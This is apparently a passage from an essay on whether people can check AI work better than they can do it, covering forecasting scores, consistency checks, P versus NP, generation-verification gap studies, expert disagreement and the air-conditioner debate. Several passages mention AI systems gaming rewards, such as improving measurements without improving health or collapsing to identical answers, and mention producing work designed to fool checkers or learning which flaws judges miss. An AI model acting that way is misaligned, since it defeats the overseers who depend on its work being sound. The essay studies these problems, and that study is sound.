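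$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. A forecaster therefore does best by giving an honest and accurate probability, even though nobody ever learns what the true probability was.

One result is very weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the event happens, the 90% forecast gets the better score. It takes roughly 80 independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its typical chance variation.

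The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different formula with the same property. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the site's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. AI has therefore caught up with the best people at a task where experts are weak, though the team comparison doesn't show that it has passed them.

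### Results that come late or only once

Metaculus questions usually resolve within months, but other results take much longer to measure. Wei mentions a new diet, which takes seconds to propose but years to test. If each trial takes five years, a researcher can learn from only eight rounds in a forty-year career, while AlphaGo Zero played more than a million games a day. A simulation could give faster results, but somebody would have to judge whether it was accurate.

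Other results come soon enough but don't reveal which part of the work was responsible. Wentworth's company of a hundred workers, from the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, has this problem. If each worker is right 99% of the time, a failure raises the chance that a given worker's part was faulty only from 1% to about 1.6%.

Learning from such results takes an enormous number of attempts. Suppose one worker improves from 99% to perfect. The chance that the whole product works becomes

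$$0.99^{99} \approx 0.370 \quad \text{instead of} \quad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$$

The company would have to launch the product about 136,000 times with the old worker and as many times with the new one before the difference in results was twice its typical variation by chance. A Go program also has to solve a credit assignment problem, but it can play millions of games. A company can't repeat an expensive product launch that often, and a government can't keep rerunning history to learn which clause of a treaty prevented a war. Testing each part separately would help, as it does with a Lean proof, but only if failures don't come from how the parts fit together.

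### Aims that nobody can measure

Silver and Sutton suggest turning a vague aim into a mixture of measurements. A person who wants to get fitter could let a system use their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then tell it whether they are satisfied so that it can adjust the mixture. This could work well for fitness, but it still needs a human judge, who has much less to do. The system may also find ways to improve the measurements without making the person healthier.

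Some aims, such as finding the best refrigerator for Wentworth, have no obvious measure of success. Success is even harder to measure in diplomacy and moral philosophy, which are Ye and Benton's examples. A treaty's signatories may want different things from it, and no later event will settle whether a moral argument was sound. A system could learn to predict which arguments philosophers accept, but that would again be training on human judgement.

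### Checking whether answers agree

People can sometimes find an AI's mistakes without knowing the right answer, by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers conflict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and found that a superhuman chess engine could give opposite evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. At least one evaluation had to be wrong, though no human player could say which. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse over time, which is impossible because a record can only improve. In a test on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

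*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure such contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. If the forecaster will bet at those odds, someone can sell it a $1 bet on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The guaranteed profit of 20 cents measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and it can be calculated before anyone votes. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to score better once the results came in.

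A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one, but answers can also be consistent and wrong. A forecaster who gives the weaker candidate a 90% chance and the stronger one 10% is consistent, and so is a moral theory that follows rigorously from a terrible premise. A system trained only to avoid contradictions could become very consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues have also published a set of questions that will resolve in 2028, when researchers can compare the consistency of today's forecasters with their accuracy.

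## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes, although mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 150 years. If most work is like this, people can judge far more than they can do, as Leike's examples of sport and smartphones suggest. Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this idea since the 1970s, and AI researchers sometimes use it to argue that checking work is generally easier than doing it.

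### P and NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Strictly, both classes contain only yes-or-no questions, and a question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

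One problem in NP is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes a whole formula true. For example:

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or not } B) \text{ and } (B \text{ or not } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } B \text{ or not } C)$$

Suppose someone proposes that A is false, B is true and C is false. To check this, you read the five brackets and see that each contains at least one true statement. To find the solution yourself, you could try all eight combinations, only one of which works. If you start with every letter true and change the last letter first, you find it on the sixth try.

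Every extra letter doubles the number of combinations but adds little to the work of checking one. With 100 letters there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods work well on many practical formulas, but nobody has found one that takes polynomial time on every formula.

In a version called 3-SAT, each bracket has three entries. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved this either way.

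### A smaller gap than expected

Many researchers also assumed something stronger, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns the hardest 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables. It holds that any method for solving them needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by

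$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. But the improvement is tiny for any formula of realistic size. If we ignore the constant in the $O$ and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent still equals $n$ at 65,536 variables. It falls to three quarters of $n$ at about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ variables and to half at about $10^{77}$.

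The algorithm is even less practical than this suggests. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the brackets in the example), too many for any computer to store.

The result also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow points out that it doesn't help with the Traveling Salesman problem (finding a short round trip through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best known method for it still takes roughly $2^n$ steps.

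As far as anyone knows, finding a solution is still far harder than checking one. However, researchers had used the hypothesis for decades to argue that other problems were hard. Those arguments have lost their support, although their conclusions may still be true. The long failure to find a faster method turned out to be weak evidence that none existed.

### What NP leaves out

Wentworth objects that we can learn little about work in general from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP are different, some of those problems are hard to solve, but that isn't evidence about how many other kinds of work are easy to check.

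He offers a case in which checking is harder. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is easy. One that prints a word and then stops will do. But no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If there were such a method, someone could write a program that used it to predict the program's own behaviour and then did the opposite, running forever if the method predicted that it would halt and halting otherwise. The method would be wrong about that program, so no such method can exist.

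Christiano replied that people's confidence in checking mostly comes from experience. For instance, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but checking one of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", so in practice you would ask for a taller pile.

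The same goes for programs. Someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds a contradiction. They don't have to work out whether the program halts, because they can send it back and ask for one that is easier to check.

This reply seems right about borderline cases. A customer needs to be able to judge only the programs they are willing to accept, not every possible program. They lose little by refusing unclear work when a plain version exists, as it does here. They lose more when the best available work is hard to understand, which is also a problem for Leike's plan to reject work that comes without adequate evidence.

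### Work that someone designed to fool the checker

Wentworth answered that refusing unclear work helps only when the work looks unclear. An adversary would search for work that seems fine but isn't, so the customer would never think to send it back. He also argued that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review.

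Christiano replied that, by that standard, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks people can delegate work to AI if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud, even if they aren't nearly certain to catch it. Christiano's standard is reasonable during training, because even a modest chance of detection lowers the average score of flawed work and so pushes a system away from producing it. It is much less reassuring if one missed flaw could cause a disaster, or if the system learns which flaws its judges always miss.

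Christiano's more important argument is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, even if it was hard to find. A defender has to examine a whole program to find a weakness that an attacker has hidden in one place. People could therefore have AI systems search for flaws and then check the ones they report. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. He asked for an example of a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

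Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people wouldn't notice flaws of that kind. He added that juries are unreliable even though lawyers explain the weaknesses in each other's cases. Another commenter suggested other reasons why juries are unreliable. Christiano's best answer to the lack of examples was that people can look for them in fields where they eventually learn the truth. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their explanation.

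Another participant agreed that a single flaw is easy to confirm but pointed out that confirming flaws doesn't show that a program has no others. People could fix one reported problem after another without ever having good reason to think they had found the last. Sometimes fixing one problem makes another worse. For example, it is easy to design a medical test that never misses a disease, or one that never raises a false alarm, but much harder to design one that avoids both errors.

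Satisfiability has the same asymmetry. One combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula proves that it has a solution. To prove that a formula has none, you have to rule out every combination, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such formula. Claiming that a program has a flaw is like claiming that a formula has a solution, and claiming that a program has no flaws is like claiming that a formula has no solution.

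A failed search for flaws is still evidence. Suppose that half of all programs of some kind have a serious flaw, and that a good search finds it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

A second, independent search that finds nothing reduces the chance of a flaw to about 1%. This estimate applies to ordinary mistakes. If an adversary chose a flaw that both searches would miss, the second search adds almost no assurance, and the first may not have added much either.

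### Asking for a proof

Other participants in the discussion argued that the halting example leaves out a customer's option to ask for a reason to believe that the program halts. The producer often has one. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the result has exactly two prime factors, while a checker who sees only the result has to factor it, which is much harder, as in Yudkowsky's example. But if the producer also hands over the primes, the checker can quickly test that they are prime and multiply them. A checker can also reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

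This answers the halting example well. But as with the Riemann hypothesis, somebody has to state exactly what the proof must establish, and nobody can do that for a good treaty or a moving story.

Wentworth is therefore right that P and NP can't support a claim about work in general, and Christiano is right that a checker who can refuse work and demand reasons is much better off than one who has to judge whatever they're given. Complexity theory can't settle the remaining dispute about how often a flaw in real work would escape every search that people and their AI systems can make.

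### Defining the gap

Researchers can, however, measure how well a language model does a task and how well it checks the same task. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

The model $f$ produces answers and the model $g$ checks them. Often $f$ and $g$ are the same model. $J(f)$ is the average score of $f$'s answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the average score after $g$ has filtered them.

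If the checker simply accepts or rejects each answer, the gap depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and $e$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)e} - a$$

Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, and its checker accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the model's original 40%. If the checker also accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the gap would be zero, even though it would still accept most of the right ones.

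The same checker adds less when a model is already good. If 90 out of 100 answers were right, it would raise accuracy to 96%, a gap of only 6 points. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, which gives 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

A positive gap means that a model sometimes produces answers better than its average and that the checker can identify them. If every attempt is wrong, choosing among them doesn't help.

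### Puzzles and mathematics

Song and colleagues took 128 answers to each question from models of many sizes. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while larger ones could improve their results this way. With some ways of checking, the gain as a share of the room for improvement grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model.

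Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four Sudoku, and only the largest models showed a gap between checking and solving. The general form of Sudoku is a standard example in complexity theory of a problem whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular model can check them. A model with 72 billion parameters solved about 9% of the puzzles per attempt, and filtering its answers raised this to about 26%. A model a tenth of the size solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering. The researchers suspect that the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku.

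Newer models seem to gain less from checking their own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task, including 3-SAT and Sudoku. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, but models trained to reason gained very little from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is because such models already check their work as they go. Models from the Qwen3 family used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A small gain from checking can therefore mean that the model already checked its work while answering.

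The gap can also disappear during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, then rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. But on one large set of problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its answers matched each other whether or not they were correct, so the reward no longer favored correct ones.

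Full proofs are harder to check than final answers because a single bad step can ruin them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that when three models checked their own work on very difficult mathematics, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the comparison is lenient. A checker that called every step correct would score as well at checking as the model had at writing, so any real skill would put checking ahead.

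*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a tougher test. It asks models to prove results at the level of university courses and doctoral exams, and to judge 888 proofs that experts had marked. The best prover, GPT-5.5, solved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. As a checker, it accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, but it missed the real error in many of those rejections. It rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs for a sound reason.

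Other models accepted far too many invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones. It got 40% of the doctoral problems right, and if it judged its own proofs at those same rates, only 51% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. For GPT-5.5, checking would raise the share of valid proofs from 49% to 74%. These estimates are rough because Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, and the proofs came from several models. They suggest that checking helps on advanced mathematics, and that the models' main weakness as judges is accepting invalid proofs.

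Training can reduce this weakness. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert assessments, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. The model judged new proofs considerably better than GPT-5.5 did.

### Facts

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found that having models check their own answers made almost no difference. The largest model in this test answered 41% correctly, and checking changed that by less than a percentage point. They had expected this, because a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, and thinking about the question again doesn't help.

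In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also forgot how to produce the answer sooner than how to recognise it. With enough exposure to a fact, though, most models could do both.

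GPT-5.4 had a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right final score half the time, but when Davidson and colleagues proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If Alice and Bob disagree about a game and Alice is right, the model would accept Alice's score and reject Bob's in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of cases, and do the reverse in 2.4%, assuming the two judgements are independent.

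Some of this advantage comes from the form of the question. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct final score. The two studies also got their wrong answers from different sources. Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, and a model that names the wrong capital of a country will probably also judge that answer correct. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, so the model had no particular tendency to favour them, which made the mistakes easier to catch.

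The models also updated their answers more fully than their judgments. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. A judge with this weakness would approve work based on outdated facts.

### Stories

Creative writing has no correct answers to compare with. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the best. A stronger AI, GPT-5.2, judged the chosen stories better than the models' usual ones. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the bigger of the two models compared.

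This measurement relied on GPT-5.2's judgments, so an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which used human annotators, is better evidence. They trained a model with four billion parameters, using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge. The judge first compared stories on one quality, such as plot, and the researchers added more qualities as training went on. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. The model had therefore learned to write better than its judge, without human ratings or a stronger teacher.

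Even after training, the model's stories beat those of a related model three and a half times its size in only 28% of comparisons, up from 2% before. Training made it a much better writer than its judge, but it was still worse than many other models. The experiment doesn't show whether the same method could make a model that already writes excellently better than the best human writers.

### Judging without being able to do the task

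The clearest evidence that a model can check work it can't do comes from a problem about routes. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. You can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one is another problem that computer scientists believe is hard in general. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a language model on pairs of routes, one a Hamiltonian cycle and the other not. On networks it had never seen, the model picked the right route 99.3% of the time. It never produced a correct route when asked, even for the networks it had trained on.

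This is surprising because the model's scores came from its own tendency to write each answer. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model writes answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ was the probability before training, the score is

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. The score measures how much training has changed the probability, and the probability itself can stay tiny. Suppose the model originally had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct route. If training makes this 150 times more likely and makes wrong routes no more likely, the model scores the correct route higher but still writes it only about once in 7 billion attempts. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge every answer correctly in this way without becoming much better at producing one.

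The result supports the first view's basic claim, since a judge can be almost perfect at judging a task it can't do at all. But the model learned from pairs that a program had labelled correctly. For a task where nobody is an expert, someone would first have to find a way to supply correct labels.

### When the producer is better than the checker

People who judge a superhuman system, unlike a model that checks its own answers, are judging work from something more capable than they are. Song and colleagues tested a version of this by pairing producer and checker models of different sizes. Better checkers produced larger gaps, but when the checker stayed the same and the producer improved, the gap shrank because the producer's mistakes were harder to spot.

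However, a weaker checker isn't always much worse. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models at judging proofs of competition problems. They were also up to 25% less consistent, but better instructions largely removed the difference, and with them one model with 35 billion parameters performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking proofs, at least for competition problems, seems to take less ability than the best models have.

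A judge's record on ordinary work may be a poor guide to how well they will judge better work. Take the checker that accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtle enough that the checker accepts 80% of them too. The checker's approval then gives no information about whether an answer is right. No one could detect this change from the verdicts alone, because the checker would still accept most answers, and most of those would still be right.

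## How well do people judge work they cannot do?

Most of those experiments used AI models as checkers, but the question of whether people can judge work they couldn't do themselves is much older. In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers the view that only a doctor can judge a doctor, and answers that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic, defended people who criticise plays they could not have written. He said you may scold a carpenter who has made you a bad table even though you cannot make one yourself.

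All these people judge something by using it. The guest knows whether the food was good, and Johnson's customer knows whether the table wobbles. But the guest may not taste that the kitchen kept the fish too warm, and the customer can't see that the glue will give way in five years. People are good judges of how well something serves them now, but much less able to judge whether it is sound, because that can depend on things that brief use doesn't reveal.

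### Does doing a task help people judge it?

*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) tested how well professional players, coaches and sports journalists could predict whether a free throw would go in. Participants watched films that stopped at different moments, some before the ball had left the thrower's hands. The players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than the coaches and journalists, who had comparable experience of watching basketball. The players were already more accurate before the ball left the hand, so they were probably judging from the thrower's body movements.

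This advantage depended on the film stopping early. If it had run to the end, even a novice would have known whether the ball went in. Experience of doing a task may therefore matter most when the judge can't see the outcome, as when someone rates a research plan by reading it. We can't tell from the study whether playing taught these people to see more or whether people who see more tend to become professionals.

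*EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts and non-experts judge 11 physical activities, including basketball, bike repair, cooking and the violin. People watched a clip, usually less than ten seconds long, and chose which of five comments described it correctly. Some wrong comments identified a real mistake but explained it incorrectly. For example, a basketball player who doesn't bend their knees won't jump as high, but the wrong comment might say that the ball won't spin.

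Non-experts chose correctly 62% of the time and experts 82%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the non-experts had about two thirds of the experts' advantage over guessing. The gap between the two groups was largest in bike repair (55% against 81%) and smallest in cooking (67% against 80%), perhaps because most people cook.

The test somewhat favours experts, because its correct answers came from expert commentary. It measures how much of what a coach sees is also visible to an untrained person. Choosing the better of two performances, as people do in RLHF, would probably be easier than picking out the right explanation of a fault.

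Judges who lack a skill may also fail to realise it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar, then asked them how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

Critics have argued that much of this pattern is statistical. Suppose every student guessed that they were at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 47 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 28, even though all of them had equal self-knowledge. Luck adds to the effect, since some students land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day.

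A less famous part of the study is more relevant to judging, and the criticism is weaker against it. Kruger and Dunning asked their best and worst grammar students to mark five other people's tests. The worst students marked less accurately, and they didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better answers. But marking a grammar answer takes almost the same knowledge as giving one, as with the trivia questions on which models gained nothing from checking themselves. The result may not hold for tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

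### Poems and stories

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reports two experiments with mostly non-expert readers. In the first, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in the same poet's style. They correctly identified which were human 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and on average they rated the AI poems higher. They gave lower ratings when they were told that a poem was by an AI.

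Porter and Machery suggest that these readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. A model trained on such readers' comparisons would learn to write simpler poems. Most readers may want that, and on Aristotle's view the guest is entitled to prefer the simpler dish. But the training would not reward qualities that readers discover only on a third or fourth reading.

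Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Graduate-trained writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers chose between passages without knowing which were written by AI. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. Lay readers' preferences were mixed.

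The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI's writing. Their odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87, and lay readers also shifted towards the AI. The experts' earlier preference for the human writing supports the idea that they notice faults other people miss. Their later preference suggests that a system can satisfy expert judges too, at least over a page or so, if it has enough good examples to learn from. Nobody in the experiment had to judge whether a whole novel was coherent.

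### When experts disagree

Expert judges may not share a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists followed the same written instructions to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each answer on eight aspects of its safety and quality.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the people rating them. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.4 the minimum acceptable. The psychiatrists' agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30. On one aspect, they agreed less than they would have by chance, according to a related measure.

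The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about ADHD. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the differences were consistent. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent way of working. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

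Developers commonly average scores like these. If three psychiatrists score an answer 5, 3 and 1, the average is 3, the same as for an answer all three found mediocre. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the two answers alike, although one psychiatrist thought the first was excellent and another thought it was terrible.

There were only three raters, and they saw isolated messages without the history a psychiatrist would normally have. But Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians often disagree about real patients too. In trials of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement on some conditions was as low as 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One review of many studies found that clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

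Experts in another field agreed much more closely. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge AI answers about the news using detailed written standards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two experts was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of the quality of an answer's sources. Agreement on political neutrality was 0.72.

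Goldfarb and several colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds evaluation systems this way. They revised any standard that experts kept disagreeing about, which makes agreement more likely but doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. Written instructions can't fully explain the difference, because the psychiatrists had them too. Whether a news source is reliable may be a narrower question than how to answer someone who is thinking about suicide.

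Feedback probably matters as well. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition can be trusted only when the field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback on their judgements. Chess players find out within hours whether a move was a mistake, but a psychiatrist who rates an AI's reply to an invented message never finds out how it would have affected a patient.

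### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also tested AI researchers' judgement by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the test in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, which matches the 77% agreement that Leike cites as good news.

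It is easy to see why people draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If both chose at random, they would agree on

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of them. Agreement of 77% is clearly better than that, and by Leike's estimate the reviewers spent about a hundredth of the time that went into writing the papers.

However, most of the agreement is about which papers to reject. If the committees disagree on 23% of papers, each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects. Those make up 46% of the papers it accepts, so an accepted paper would have had nearly an even chance of rejection by the other committee.

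In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also reports 94% agreement about accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a special mention. Very few papers are rated that highly, so if this figure counts every submission, much of the agreement could come from chance, as it could with the judges of freelance work.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had organised the first experiment, followed up the papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations for accepted papers, but they did for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, since they depend partly on fashion. But if the conclusion is right, it is a problem for training a system to do better research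 than people, because the system's judges would have to tell good papers from excellent ones.

### The air-conditioner dispute

In 2022, Wentworth and Christiano argued about whether buyers can judge a portable air conditioner. The top-rated new model Wentworth found on Amazon averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars, and only 4 of its 104 ratings were one-star. He thought its single hose was a serious fault that no reviewer had mentioned.

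An air conditioner has to send heat outdoors. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air, heats it and blows it back out. A one-hose model heats air from the room and blows that out, so warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. A buyer feels the cold air from the machine but doesn't connect the machine with the warm air leaking in elsewhere. Wentworth argued that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood this.

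Christiano agreed that some cooling is lost but thought the loss was moderate. The air leaving through the hose is much hotter than the air outdoors, so it carries out more heat than the replacement air brings in. He estimated the share of the cooling that is lost as

$$\frac{T_{\text{outdoor}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}$$

If the temperature is 90°F outdoors, 80°F indoors and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano expected 25% to 30% in practice. Official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the review site Wirecutter seemed to support him. He also thought it unwise to trust a clever argument over the reports of so many satisfied buyers.

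Wentworth found weaknesses in both the official rating and Wirecutter's test. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room, so warm air leaking in hardly affected the result. Wirecutter measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. Buyers who relied on experts could therefore have overrated the machine.

Wentworth proposed an experiment in *Preregistration* (2022) and explained that its result mattered to people who work on AI safety because, if serious faults in ordinary products usually go unnoticed, people can't rely on noticing serious faults in AI. He admitted that he had picked an example that suited him, so being right about it would be weak evidence for his general view, but being wrong even then would count against it.

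Wentworth planned to attach a second, cardboard hose to his own air conditioner and measure how much cooler than the outdoors it made a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the temperature difference by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano's estimate of the lost efficiency implied an increase of 33% to 43%.

Both predictions were wrong. Wentworth reports in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the second hose increased the difference by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But he also found that the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors with the machine switched off. Cooler neighbouring rooms probably explain much of this, or the building may have been slow to warm up. Either way, his measure included cooling that the air conditioner didn't do.

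Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses cooled it by 5.1°F, which is close to the doubling he had predicted. He told readers to be suspicious because he had chosen this analysis after seeing the results. The choice matters because the outdoor temperature changed during the day. If we instead subtract 13.1°F from the original differences of 18.7°F and 22.2°F, we get 5.6°F and 9.1°F, which makes two hoses about 63% better than one.

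Christiano's formula was more accurate than his forecast. The exhaust was cooler than he had assumed, and with the measured temperatures the formula predicted an improvement of 75% to 180%. His later best estimate of the loss when cooling from 85°F to 70°F was about 40%, which means adding a second hose would give an improvement of about 67%. Wentworth endorsed his summary.

Wentworth and a commenter disagreed about whether buyers had made a mistake. Wentworth noted that a hose costs about $20 and the machine $300 to $500, so he still thought informed buyers would want the second hose. The commenter, who had designed consumer products, replied that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is as cool as most people want. Two-hose models are already available.

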